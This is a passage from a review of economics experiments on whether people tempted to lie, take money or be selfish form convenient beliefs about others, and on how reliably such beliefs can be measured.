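| Tokens the allocator takes | Seller's pay if he refuses the side payment | Seller's pay if he accepts it |
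|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 pesos | 9 pesos |
| 8 | 3 pesos | 6 pesos |

A seller would do better to refuse the side payment if he knew he could lose at most two tokens, but to accept it if he expected to lose eight. Allocators who forgot that sellers did not know the limit would therefore expect more corruption when their own limit was high, which is what Di Tella and colleagues found.

Two of the replications fit this reading fairly well. In Pittsburgh, where the instructions made clear what sellers knew, the difference in estimates for all sellers nearly vanished. In Cologne, sellers gained by accepting however much the allocator took, so a seller who knew the limit would have had little reason to act differently. Even allocators who forgot that sellers didn't know the limit should therefore have had similar beliefs under either limit. But this reading doesn't explain why the difference reversed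 in Cologne, and it explains the original basic game less well, since those sellers lost nothing by accepting unless the allocator gave tokens away.

The observers in Zurich provide a more direct test of information projection. Some had read the low-limit instructions and others the high-limit ones, so they too could have forgotten that sellers didn't know the limit. Ging-Jehli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' beliefs. This is only weak evidence against information projection, because with fewer than 30 observers in each group, the study had less than an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the allocators.

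None of the corruption games rules out that allocators project their own greed onto others, because the higher limit that gave people a stronger motive also let them take more. Allocators in Pittsburgh divided the tokens before stating their beliefs, unlike those in the original modified game. Neither order rules out projection, because an allocator who states her belief first can still project what she plans to take. The pre-emptive taking game also has neutral observers, but its players showed no overall bias for motivated belief or projection to explain.

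Comparing an allocator's beliefs about her own seller with her beliefs about other sellers could help separate motive from projection, since projection should affect both similarly. The Pittsburgh results hint at a motive, because beliefs about the allocator's own seller moved much more than beliefs about other sellers.

But one question asked for a percentage and the other for a yes or no. If an allocator's estimate of the share of corrupt sellers rises from 48% to 52%, it changes by only 4 points, but her best guess about her own seller switches from no to yes. If many allocators are close to the middle, a small change in what they believe about everyone can look like a large change in what they believe about one person. An experimenter could avoid this by asking for a probability in both cases.

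### Employers who profit from a willing worker

*Motivated Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Gao, 2026) describes a planned experiment at University College London in which people are tempted to give another person a lot of work and estimate how much work that person is willing to do. This separates the temptation from the estimate, since an employer who notices her own greed has no obvious reason to conclude that workers enjoy tedious tasks.

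In each task, participants count symbols in a grid. They first state the largest number of tasks, from 0 to 25, that they would do for a fixed payment. A computer then draws a number in the same range. If it is no higher than the number they stated, they do that many tasks and receive the payment. Otherwise they do no tasks and receive nothing. Participants do best to answer honestly, because overstating their number could leave them doing more work than the payment is worth to them, and understating it could make them miss a payment they would gladly have worked for.

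The computer then randomly makes each participant an employer or a worker. Employers decide how many tasks, from 0 to 25, to assign to a worker. They earn either 5 or 25 cents for each task they assign, whether or not the worker does it, so assigning the maximum earns them $1.25 or $6.25. They then estimate how many tasks the worker was willing to do. Workers don't assign tasks, but estimate how many tasks another worker was willing to do. Participants can earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

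Gao plans to fit the estimates to an equation of this form:

estimate = α + β × (1 for employers, 0 for workers) + γ × own willingness + other characteristics.

Here γ measures how strongly people's estimates follow their own willingness to work (social projection). β measures how much higher employers' estimates are than those of equally willing workers. Participants state their own willingness before they have a role, so the role can't have influenced it. Gao predicts that β will be positive, and that employers who earn 25 cents per task will give higher estimates than those who earn 5 cents.

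Such estimates probably involve projection. *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* also examines how people predict others' willingness to work, and mentions managers who must allow for their workers' fatigue when assigning projects. Gao will test for projection among the workers, who have nothing to gain from any particular estimate.

This is a better test of motive than the corruption game, but its result could have another explanation. Employers choose a number of tasks between 0 and 25 and then estimate the worker's willingness on the same scale. Someone who has just written 22 may start the estimate from 22 and adjust too little, as people often do with a number they have recently considered. Higher pay per task would increase this bias by raising the first number. Asking some employers for their estimate after they learn of the bonus but before they assign any tasks would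 help to separate this bias from motive.

Employers also guess what a neutral worker would estimate for the same person. An employer whose own estimate is higher than that guess may be partly aware of her bias. Workers guess what their employer believes about them and what another worker would believe, which tests whether people expect motivated beliefs in others.

Near the end, employers can revise their assignment based on how much the worker was actually willing to do. Gao suggests that those who decline may be protecting a convenient belief. But an employer who cares only about the bonus also has no reason to revise, because she earns it whatever the worker wants. Declining would be stronger evidence of a protected belief if it were common among employers who had assigned fewer tasks than they could, since they gave up some money and presumably cared about the worker.

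Gao registered the study in July 2026 and planned to collect data from 800 participants that month. If nearly all pass the attention check, the comparison between employers and workers should have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In Zurich, high-limit and low-limit allocators' estimates for all sellers differed by more than twice that much. As of August 2026, the registry listed no results.

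## How people tempted to lie or keep money treat information about others

In the corruption game, people judged a partner they could take money from. The shopper, however, has a belief about people she will never deal with. The experiment closest to her situation is about lying. Participants guess what an earlier group did when it could lie for money, and only some of them are told that they will soon face the same temptation.

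### A belief about others, then a private dice roll

Bicchieri and colleagues recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone first read the rules of a dice task. A participant rolls a die on a screen and types in the result, earning 25 cents for typing a five and nothing for any other number. The researchers promised that they could not trace the real roll.

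Participants then answered one question about an earlier group that had done this task. Some said whether most of that group had lied for their own benefit (an empirical belief), and others said whether most had called such lying acceptable (a normative belief). A correct answer earned 25 cents. About half of the participants knew before answering that they would roll the die themselves, and the rest learned this only afterwards. Another group rolled without answering any question.

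Of the 100 people in the earlier group, 83 disapproved of lying and 37 reported a five. Honest reports would have produced about 17 fives, so roughly a quarter of those who rolled something else must have lied. So the correct answers were that most people had been honest and most disapproved of lying.

| Question | Knew they would roll? | Said most people lied, or approved of lying | Reported a five | Implied share of liars among those who rolled another number |
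|---|---|---|---|---|
| What others did | No | 38.1% | 21.4% | 6% |
| What others did | Yes | 62.7% | 40.5% | 29% |
| What others approved of | No | 34.9% | 38.0% | 26% |
| What others approved of | Yes | 39.4% | 40.2% | 28% |
| None | Yes | – | 34.7% | 22% |

People who knew about the roll were 25 percentage points more likely to say that most of the earlier group had lied, and they lied much more themselves. Beliefs about approval shifted by less than 5 points, which could easily be chance. With about 128 people in each group, the true shift could be as large as 16 points, but the difference between the two shifts is unlikely to be chance.

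The follow-up experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues fits this difference. When people learned that most others had been honest, 77% inferred that most disapproved of lying, but only 48% of those who learned that most disapproved inferred that most had been honest.

The people who didn't know about the roll can serve as neutral observers. Those who knew were wrong more often, so their bias was absolute as well as relative. In the Zurich corruption game, by contrast, the most tempted players held about the same beliefs as observers. The bias also cost money. Someone who answered wrongly and then lied earned 25 cents, the same as someone who answered correctly and then honestly reported a losing number.

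All these figures come from the 2019 version of the paper, where Bicchieri and colleagues present the work as a study of lying. By 2020, they had changed the title and were calling their account a dual-self model. In the 2023 article, they present the work as a study of beliefs about norms, and say that a key ingredient of the distortion is the difference between what people infer from honest behaviour and what they infer from disapproval. The main conclusion is still that people distort such beliefs to justify serving themselves.

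### Could people have projected a lie they had not yet told?

Participants gave their answers before they rolled, so they can't have been fitting their beliefs to a lie they had already told (ex-post rationalization). But those who knew they would roll may already have planned to report a five. They could have treated that plan as evidence about other people, or assumed others did the same. Those who didn't know they would roll had also read about the task and could imagine what they would do, but they had less reason to think about it.

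The researchers asked 252 people what others had done, and half of those asked knew about the roll.

| Belief and report | Did not know about the roll | Knew about the roll |
|---|---|---|
| Thought most were honest, reported another number | 66 | 36 |
| Thought most were honest, reported a five | 12 | 11 |
| Thought most lied, reported another number | 33 | 39 |
| Thought most lied, reported a five | 15 | 40 |

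Among those who knew about the roll, 30 fewer people trusted others and reported a losing number, while 25 more distrusted others and reported a five. The numbers for the other two combinations hardly changed. This suggests that people mostly used distrust to let themselves tell a lie they would not otherwise have told. If they had wanted only to feel better about lying, their beliefs would have changed without affecting their reports.

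Once they had the chance to lie, people who learned about the roll late did so about a fifth as often as the others. Projection alone can't explain this difference. If people's plans shaped their beliefs and the beliefs had no further effect, both groups should have lied equally often.

A combination of projection and conformity could explain this without anyone wanting an excuse. People who know about the roll might first decide to lie and then assume that others lied too, while people who don't know about it might first conclude that most others were honest and then copy them. However, about 70% of the people who knew about the roll seem to have been willing to tell the truth, and if they had projected that intention, they should have thought others were honest too. They might instead have projected their temptation, assuming that others gave in to it even though they themselves resisted.

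The table also shows the false consensus effect. Of the people who knew about the roll, 78% of those who reported a five thought that most others had lied, compared with 52% of those who reported another number. About 21 of the 126 people should have actually rolled a five. If their beliefs resembled those of people who reported other numbers, then nearly all of the 30 or so who lied about rolling a five thought that most others had lied.

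### What selfish and generous people expect of others

In *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2013) compared the beliefs of people with different attitudes to others' money. At a university in Barcelona, 120 people played the role of dictator, who divides money with a receiver who has no say. Each dictator made 16 choices between three options. In one choice, the dictator could have 17 units of money and leave the receiver 8, or give up one unit to either raise the receiver's share to 15 or cut it to 1. A unit was worth 25 euro cents.

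Iriberri and Rey-Biel sorted 116 of the dictators into four types by their choices. Selfish dictators almost always took the most for themselves. Welfare maximisers often paid to help the receiver, and competitive dictators often paid to harm the receiver. Inequity-averse dictators tended to help a receiver who had less than they did, and sometimes harmed one who had more. After making their choices, all of them estimated what ten other dictators in the room had chosen and earned more for better estimates.

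| Type | Number | Estimated share of selfish choices | Estimated share of helpful choices | Estimated share of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 55 | 89% | 7% | 5% |
| Welfare maximising | 22 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Inequity averse | 24 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Competitive | 15 | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| **Actual choices** | | **72%** | **20%** | **8%** |

Half of the selfish dictators had beliefs that best fitted a pattern in which 99% of choices are selfish. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that selfish people show the false consensus effect more than others. But welfare maximisers underestimated the share of selfish choices by 17 percentage points, as much as selfish dictators overestimated it.

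Welfare maximisers overestimated by 11 points how many others chose as they did. The wish for an excuse can't explain this error, because they had given up money to help strangers. Selfish dictators overestimated by 17 points and competitive ones by 18, so that wish might account for a few points on top of ordinary projection. Even that is uncertain, because people stated their beliefs only after choosing, and because it is easier to overestimate how many people make a rare choice than a common one.

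### Choosing what to find out

The shopper could also ask more people what they did with extra change, or avoid finding out. Rimbaud and Soldà (2024), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, studied this kind of choice with a game in which one player, the trustor, can either take a sure payment or let the other, the trustee, divide a sum between them. The trustee doesn't know whether the trustor gave up a large payment or a small one. If it was large, the trustor presumably expects a lot back, since otherwise she would have taken the payment.

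The trustee can consult two free sources before deciding how much to return. One sometimes reveals that the payment was small and otherwise reveals nothing, and the other does the same for large payments. Suppose both sizes are equally likely, and each source reveals a payment of its size half the time. The chance that the payment was small then falls from 50% to 33% if the source for small payments reveals nothing, and rises to 67% if the source for large payments reveals nothing.

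A trustee who accounts for what an empty answer implies can't, on average, lower his estimate of the trustor's expectations by choosing his source of information. He gains from choosing only if he ignores that implication, or if his guilt doesn't rise steadily with his estimate. The second condition applied to Rabin's constrained shopper, because she only had to get the chance of harm below a limit.

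Rimbaud and Soldà classified 44% of trustees as people whose decisions depended on what the trustor expected. Of these, about 60% chose information about those expectations in the way that would, on average, let them return less money.

This information was about what one person expected, not about what most people do. Rimbaud and Soldà mention two earlier experiments that are closer to the shopper's case. Erte Xiao and Cristina Bicchieri found that dictators avoided information about what others gave, or thought one should give, when it had a small cost. The dictators may have wanted to protect an excuse, or they may have thought the information wasn't worth paying for. Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss found that people strategically sought or avoided information about how much others donated.

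People may also choose which moral rule to apply. *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* proposes that when two moral motives conflict, people follow the one that suits their interest. Suppose a player's report determines how she and a stranger share some money. If an honest report gives her most of it, she can tell herself that honesty matters more than equality. If an honest report gives the stranger most of it, she can lie to make the shares equal and tell herself that fairness matters more. Neither excuse requires her to change her beliefs about other people, so a researcher who measured only those beliefs would miss both.

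### Talking to people with the same temptation

People often learn about others through conversation, where they hear opinions as well as facts. Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Are Biases Contagious?*, tested online whether talking makes convenient beliefs stronger. In their experiment, player A either split £5 equally with player B or kept £4 of it. With another £5, half of the Bs had the same two options, while the computer imposed an equal split on the rest. No A knew which kind of B they had, so B could not infer anything about A from B's own options.

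The Bs then guessed whether their own A had split the money equally, earning £2.50 if they were right. Before deciding anything, some had chatted for three minutes with another B who had the same options. Some had also read remarks by two celebrities, one who complained that people are selfish nowadays and one who was thankful for the good people around him.

| Before deciding | Thought A was selfish, if B had no choice | Thought A was selfish, if B had a choice | Gap (points) |
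|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, no remarks | 42% | 62% | 20 |
| Chat only | 37% | 44% | 7 |
| Remarks only | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| Remarks and chat | About 37% | About 53% | 16 |

Across the experiment, 51% of the As were selfish. Without chat or remarks, Bs who could be selfish themselves were much more likely to think that A had been selfish. As in the corruption game, this could be because they wanted an excuse or because they projected their own greed onto A. Grunewald and colleagues also asked how many of 100 earlier As had kept the £4. Those estimates bear more directly on the false consensus effect, but the effect of being able to be selfish was weaker there and not always significant.

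Chatting reduced the gap from 20 points to 7, even though both people in each chat had the same temptation. One reason may be that only about a third of them voiced the convenient belief that their A had probably been selfish. People whose partner did not say this were much less likely to believe it themselves.

With the two remarks on the screen, chatting no longer reduced the gap, which rose from 10 points to 16, although this increase could easily be chance. The difference in chatting's effect between the versions with and without the remarks was only just significant (p = 0.046). The remarks contained no information about player A and didn't noticeably change what people wrote. They seem to have made people less responsive to their partners, especially to partners who did not voice the convenient belief. However, the researchers ran all the sessions without remarks before any of those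 with them, so differences between the two groups of participants could have contributed to the result.

Exchanging beliefs had the opposite effect in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2021), an experiment on people's beliefs about their own intelligence rather than about others' choices. Students took an intelligence test and then used a slider to show how likely they thought it was that they had scored in the top half. After 45 seconds, each could see the slider of a partner who had scored in the same half. The less confident student in a pair moved 53% of the way towards the partner on average. The more confident one moved only 9% of the way, which could have been chance.

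This made the students overconfident. Even before seeing a partner's slider, those in the bottom half put their chance of being in the top half at 59%. The less confident among them then raised their estimate by another 17 points. Students gave encouraging sliders nearly three times the weight their informativeness justified, and gave discouraging ones almost none. When the researchers assigned the groups at random, so that membership didn't depend on intelligence, seeing a partner's slider didn't systematically change students' estimates.

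The two experiments may have produced different results because people in the chats could choose what to reveal. Accusing a stranger of greed sounds unpleasant, so they often kept the convenient belief to themselves, whereas the slider automatically showed the students' beliefs. If this explanation is right, the shopper's belief may depend on whether people around her openly admit to keeping extra change. But this is a guess, because beliefs about one's own intelligence are a weak guide to beliefs about strangers' honesty.

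### Whether plain facts correct a convenient belief

People can doubt how reliable an opinion is. Oprea and Yuksel later gave each pair a test result indicating which half they were in, and told them it was correct 75% of the time. Students then gave good and bad news roughly equal weight, close to the correct amount. The test result removed most of the bias that the exchange had added, but students who had raised their estimates after seeing a more confident partner kept some of it.

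Clear evidence about other people's choices also removed the false consensus effect in Bonn, where students had little to excuse. Neither Bicchieri and colleagues, in the lying experiment, nor Grunewald and colleagues, in the chat experiment, told participants what others had actually done, so neither experiment tests whether such evidence would remove the effect in people tempted to lie or keep money.

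After the dictators in Iriberri and Rey-Biel's experiment stated their beliefs, half of them saw exactly what ten others had chosen in each of the 16 cases. Everyone then chose again, but wasn't asked about their beliefs again. Those who had seen the information chose selfishly 75% of the time, compared with 77% for those who hadn't.

The information should have surprised many selfish dictators, who had estimated that 89% of choices were selfish when the true share was 72%, but 22 of the 23 who saw it stayed selfish. The other types had underestimated how selfish people were, so they could have used the information as an excuse to become selfish. About a quarter of those who saw it did become selfish, but the share was about the same among those who didn't see it. If selfish dictators had needed their mistaken belief to justify their choices, correcting it should have made some of them more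 generous. They may have held the belief only for comfort, or they may have assumed that others were like them.

An experiment on lying by Johannes Abeler and colleagues had a similarly discouraging result. They described to participants a possible experiment in which either a very high or a very low share of people reported a winning number. This changed participants' beliefs about how common lying was, but not how much they lied. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Someone who thinks lying is common may feel less bound by the norm, but may also worry that reporting a winning number will make her look like a liar. They expected this worry to be weaker in their own experiment because it took place online.

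People may also follow others more readily when it pays. Santos-Pinto (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that lying was contagious but truth-telling was not. Charness, Naef and Sontuoso (2018), in *Opportunistic Conformism*, found that people were more likely to follow the reported majority when doing so raised their expected earnings. News that most people are honest may therefore change behaviour less than news that most people cheat, even if people believe both.

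Information can probably correct a convenient belief about others if people can't avoid it and know how accurate it is, but no experiment here shows this directly for people who are tempted. Getting them to behave better is harder. The most promising result is the low rate of lying among people who were asked to think about what others had done before finding out that they would be tempted themselves, but none of them had learned what the earlier group actually did. The shopper heard from her colleagues before the cashier made the mistake, which should help. But she heard only what they said about themselves, and she can easily tell herself that they were boasting. She would find it harder to dismiss the shop's count of how many customers had brought extra change back.

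## Do reported beliefs show what people believe?

Suppose the shopper tells a researcher that most people keep extra change. She may not have believed this when she kept the money, and might be adjusting her answer to fit what she did or giving the answer that pays best. Or she might have believed it for years and kept the money because of it. Nearly all the evidence on motivated beliefs consists of answers like hers.

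### Answers that fit what people have already done

People may change their reported beliefs to match what they have already done (ex-post rationalization), either to look consistent to the researcher or to avoid the discomfort of noticing that they acted against their own judgement. This is often impossible to distinguish from the false consensus effect. If two strangers each choose heads or tails and win a prize for matching, a player who chose heads can make her choice look sensible by saying that the other player probably chose heads too. She would say the same if she assumed that the other player was like her, or if she was hoping to win.

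To separate these explanations, researchers need a game in which matching the other player pays badly. Projection still leads a player to expect the other to choose as she did, but she can justify her choice, or hope to win, only by expecting the other to choose differently.

Folli and Wolff (2022), in *Biases in Belief Reports*, had 145 people at the University of Konstanz play such a game. Two players each chose one of four boxes, and both won 7 euros if they chose different boxes. Participants played 24 rounds with changing partners and without learning the results. After each choice, they estimated how likely others were to have chosen each box, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning another 7 euros. They were asked about their partner in that round, one other person who was not their partner, or everyone else in the session.

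| Whom the question was about | Estimated chance of the participant's own box | Participant had chosen the box they called least likely | Participant had chosen the box they called most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 23.0% | 50% | 27% |
| Another person | 20.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Their partner | 15.9% | 72% | 17% |

The estimates in the first column should be below 25%, because sensible players choose a box that they expect others to avoid. But people gave much lower estimates for their partner than for another single person, so the number of people in the question can't explain the difference. The estimates depended on whether the question was about the one person who could make them lose the prize.

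Folli and Wolff explain this as projection followed by ex-post rationalization. Suppose a player thinks that others choose the four boxes with probabilities of 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, so she chooses the fourth. She then treats her own choice as evidence about others. If she gives it a weight of 10%, the probabilities become 27%, 25%, 20% and 28%, and the fourth box now looks like the worst choice. If the question is about strangers, she can keep these estimates, since her partner may be different. If it is about her partner, they would imply that she chose badly, so she lowers her estimate for the fourth box again.

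The low estimates for partners could also mean that people don't project onto a partner at all. To check this, Folli and Wolff had 222 people play another game twice, switching roles and partners in between. Before choosing in the second game, participants estimated what people in their old role would do, so no answer could make their earlier choice look foolish. Those who had chosen "left" in that role rated "left" about 23 percentage points more likely than those who had chosen "right" did. The gap was almost the same whether the question was about their new partner or about everyone. People do seem to project onto a partner, but the wish to justify themselves can hide it.

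*Biases in Beliefs* (Bauer and Wolff, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, provides further support. When participants in the box game gave their estimates before choosing, they put the chance that their partner would choose the same box at 19.5%, up from 15.9%. Their estimates for another person hardly changed.

Folli and Wolff found no sign of wishful thinking in a test where 70 people could win 12 euros by choosing the box immediately to the left of their partner's. In some rounds, a computer replaced a player's choice with a random box, which then counted for the prize. Wishful thinkers should then have raised their estimate of the chance that their partner had chosen the box to the right of the computer's, but on average they didn't, to within about 2 points. However, the consensus effect also disappeared in these rounds. Participants may have stopped caring about a round once the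 computer replaced their choice, which would have hidden wishful thinking too.

These participants wanted to look competent, not honest. But an allocator in the corruption game who has just taken her seller's tokens might similarly call him corrupt to make herself look better, even if she didn't think so when she took them. Most studies of the false consensus effect have less of this problem because their questions are about people in general. The lying experiment avoided it by collecting beliefs before the dice roll.

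Asking people for their beliefs before they choose may change what they choose. Bauer and Wolff found that even the description of a game can change choices. They had 214 people choose 27, 30 or 33 euros in a game that paid more when others chose different amounts. When the game was described as one against the whole group, 38% chose 33 euros, compared with 57% when it was described as a series of games against single opponents, although the payoffs were the same.

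### Insurance against a bad result

Researchers usually pay for accurate estimates so that people take the question seriously. But people can use this payment to insure themselves against losing elsewhere in the experiment, which economists call hedging. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B and win a prize if they match. Each also wins a prize for correctly guessing the other's choice. Suppose both prizes are 10 euros and a player thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will choose A.

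| What she does | If the researcher pays for both tasks | If the researcher pays for one task at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A and guesses A | 60% chance of 20 euros, otherwise nothing | 60% chance of 10 euros |
| Chooses A and guesses B | 10 euros for certain | 50% chance of 10 euros |

A cautious player who expects payment for both tasks will choose A and guess B, even though she thinks A is more likely. If the researcher pays for only one task, guessing B just lowers her chance of winning.

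Blanco and colleagues tested whether people hedge in practice. They found no evidence of hedging in a game where the opportunity to hedge was hard to spot. In the matching game above, many people hedged when they could, and some who noticed the opportunity changed their own choice because they expected others to hedge.

Hedging can't explain the results of the lying experiment, because participants' earnings from the die didn't depend on what the earlier group had done. It could affect answers in the corruption game, where an allocator's tokens are worth less if her seller accepts the side payment, so betting that he accepted works as insurance. High-limit allocators usually have more tokens to insure, so they could seem more suspicious even if they didn't want an excuse. But in the original Argentine experiments, allocators earned nothing for judging their own seller correctly, so hedging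 can't explain those answers.

### Bets on outcomes that people care about

People's bets can also misrepresent their beliefs when they care about the outcome itself. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts a standard example. A woman believes that her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If money would then be worth twice as much to her, she will bet as if his chance of recovery were

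0.1 × 2 ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18%.

Guilt could have a similar effect on an allocator. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her seller is corrupt, but would enjoy her winnings only half as much if she learned that she had taken tokens from an honest man. She will bet as if the chance of corruption were 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%. A researcher might conclude that she had talked herself into thinking the seller was probably corrupt, when her belief hadn't changed. People can also like some bets more than others. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people like to bet on doing well and dislike betting on doing badly.

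Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. A researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Given his state of health, she doesn't care which he took, so she has no reason to misstate these beliefs. If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%, she should expect the following among 100 such men:

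| | Recover | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 5 | 45 |
| Drug | 15 | 35 |

Her answers should therefore be 5/20 = 25% and 45/80 = 56.25%. The researcher knows these answers and the 50% chance of a placebo, but not the rest of the table. If R is the overall chance of recovery, then 0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5, so R = 0.2. The chance of recovery with a placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 10%, which is the belief the researcher wanted to find.

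For the corruption game, a researcher could give the allocator a hint about her seller that has an even chance of being random. She would then say how likely the hint was to be random, supposing he had accepted the side payment and supposing he had refused it. If she had really talked herself into cynicism, her answers would still show it, but guilt about the money would no longer distort them. However, the method works only if people follow Bayes's rule or the researcher knows how far they depart from it, and the students in Krueger and Clement's experiments departed far from it.

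Paying people for accurate predictions can distort the choice a researcher wants to study. For example, people paid to predict their own test score could predict a low one and fail on purpose. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, worked out when researchers can pay for beliefs about a person's own choice without distorting it. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (2026) proposes also asking what people would have expected if they had chosen differently. The problem doesn't arise when participants estimate an earlier group's choices, because nothing they do can change those choices.

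### Paying for accuracy when people want an excuse

Payment may also be too weak to overcome the wish for a good self-image. *Experimental evidence on the role of beliefs in prosocial behaviour* (Xue, 2023) reports a test of this that Xue designed with Lata Gangadharan and Philip Grossman. They gave 350 online participants $2.50 each and asked them to donate 40 cents to a charity, with a 10% chance that the donation would go through, and 57% agreed.

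Participants then estimated what share of earlier participants had donated. Some earned nothing for accuracy, and others earned 40 cents for naming the exact number of donors in a group of ten. The rest made 11 choices between two options: receiving whatever one earlier participant had given (40 cents or nothing), or receiving a lottery ticket that could win 40 cents. The chance of winning the lottery rose from 0% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who thought there was a 65% chance that the earlier participant had donated should switch to the lottery when it offered 70%, so where people switch indicates what they believe.

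| Payment for accuracy | Non-donors' estimate of donors | Donors' estimate of donors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 59% | 30 |
| 40 cents for the exact number | 36% | 63% | 27 |
| List of choices | 52% | 53% | 1 |

The simple payment made no significant difference, but the gap almost disappeared with the list. Xue and her colleagues think the list shifts people's attention from their self-image to money. *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, the published article by Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue, reaches the same conclusion about prominence.

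Another explanation is that people who are unsure what to do with a list switch near the middle. Both groups' estimates were close to 50%, which was also close to the truth. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that reported probabilities can cluster more tightly than the true ones. Zihlmann (2026) found in *Compressed Beliefs* that even with well-designed payments, reports still depend on an uninformative default value that the question suggests.

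When Xue and her colleagues repeated the list with 51 people, over 90% said they had considered how likely an earlier participant was to donate. This makes complete confusion unlikely, but people can consider the odds and still shift their estimates towards 50%. A donation that only 10% of people make would be a better test, because accurate estimates would then be far from 50%.

Xue and her colleagues also argue that projection can't explain the gap, because donors' estimates were about right. But projection can leave one group's estimates accurate. If everyone would otherwise have estimated 45%, and moved 15 points towards their own choice, donors would have said 60% and non-donors 30%, which is almost exactly what the unpaid participants said.

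More sophisticated payments don't guarantee honest answers either. Folli and Wolff used a rule that gives people a better chance of a prize the closer their estimate is. In theory, honesty is the best strategy under this rule, even for people who dislike risk. But in *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that when they explained the incentives clearly, people misreported more than 40% of the time, even though they knew the true probability. Such errors probably don't explain the differences between Folli and Wolff's three questions, since all three used this kind of payment.

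### Beliefs that cause choices

Even an honest answer doesn't show whether the belief or the choice came first. Conditional cooperators, much like Bicchieri's conditional norm-followers, behave well if they expect enough others to do so. Suppose everyone returns extra change if they think at least half of people return it, and keeps it otherwise. Some people grew up among honest neighbours and think 70% return it, so they return it too. Others grew up among dishonest neighbours and think 30% return it, so they keep it. A survey would find a 40-point false consensus effect, although nobody had projected their own choice onto others or made an excuse for it.

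Researchers can separate the two directions by randomly varying either what people believe or what tempts them.

| What varies at random | If beliefs guide choices | If temptation shapes beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What people learn about others | Choices change | No change in choices is needed |
| Whether people face a temptation | No change in beliefs is needed | Beliefs change |

Both could be true, so an experiment of one kind can't rule out the other direction.

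Xue and her colleagues varied temptation by having another 325 people choose a charity and estimate how many earlier participants had donated, without being asked to donate themselves. If being asked makes people look for an excuse, these participants should have given higher estimates than those who were asked. Their estimates were 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the request could have lowered the average estimate by about 2 points at most. Even if only the 43% who refused lowered their estimates, they would have done so by about 5 points on average, far less than the gap of nearly 30 points without the list.

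In another version, 99 people gave their estimates before an unexpected request to donate. Those who later refused had estimated that 37% of people donated, while those who later gave had estimated 60%. They can't have fitted their estimates to a decision they didn't know they would face. They might have been projecting what they usually do, or been conditional cooperators.

Xue and her colleagues suggest that people have refused so many requests in their lives that their beliefs were already distorted before the experiment. If so, varying a single request wouldn't reveal the distortion. This might explain why temptation did shift beliefs in the lying experiment, which used an unfamiliar task. The temptation was also larger there, since a lie earned 25 cents, while refusing to donate saved only 4 cents on average.

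*Three Essays on Beliefs in Behavioral Economics* (Bauer, 2017) describes an experiment that gave participants different amounts of information about others' past choices. The more information they saw, the more often they chose the best option given their stated beliefs. If people mostly invented beliefs to fit their choices, the two should have matched best when they knew little, so the result suggests that their beliefs guided their choices. But these participants had no morally questionable choice to justify. In Iriberri and Rey-Biel's experiment, where participants could act selfishly, learning what others had chosen barely changed behaviour.

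Researchers can also study beliefs without asking about them. Giaccherini and Ponti (2018), in *Preference Based Subjective Beliefs*, used data on 288 students who first chose how to divide money in a task where their partner's behaviour didn't matter. These choices showed how much each student disliked having more than a partner (guilt) or less (envy). The students then decided whether to make a costly effort in a joint task, and the researchers calculated which beliefs about the partner would best explain their decisions.

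Students with more guilt seemed to expect less effort from their partner, and those with more envy seemed to expect more. Both beliefs reduced the inequality the students disliked, which suggests that preferences influence beliefs. But the calculation relies on an accurate model of the students' preferences, because any error in the model could look like a difference in beliefs.

### What a convincing test needs

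A convincing test would use the timing of Babcock's lawsuit study to separate motive from projection. Everyone would learn of the temptation before giving an estimate, but only a random half would learn of it before reading evidence about other people. All participants would give their estimates before acting, so they would have nothing to rationalize yet.

The question should ask what percentage of an earlier group gave in to the temptation. Participants would have no dealings with that group, and its behaviour wouldn't affect what they earn from their own choice. The true percentage should be far from 50%, so that accurate answers don't look like guesses at the middle. The researcher should pay for either the estimate or the choice, selected at random.

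To test whether beliefs also guide choices, the researcher could randomly assign people to see evidence from a real group that mostly resisted the temptation or from one that mostly gave in. A further set of participants who give no estimates would show whether being asked for an estimate changes behaviour.

The test also needs enough people. Individual estimates in Xue's experiment had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that much variation, a study needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 470 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. None of the corruption games was that large.
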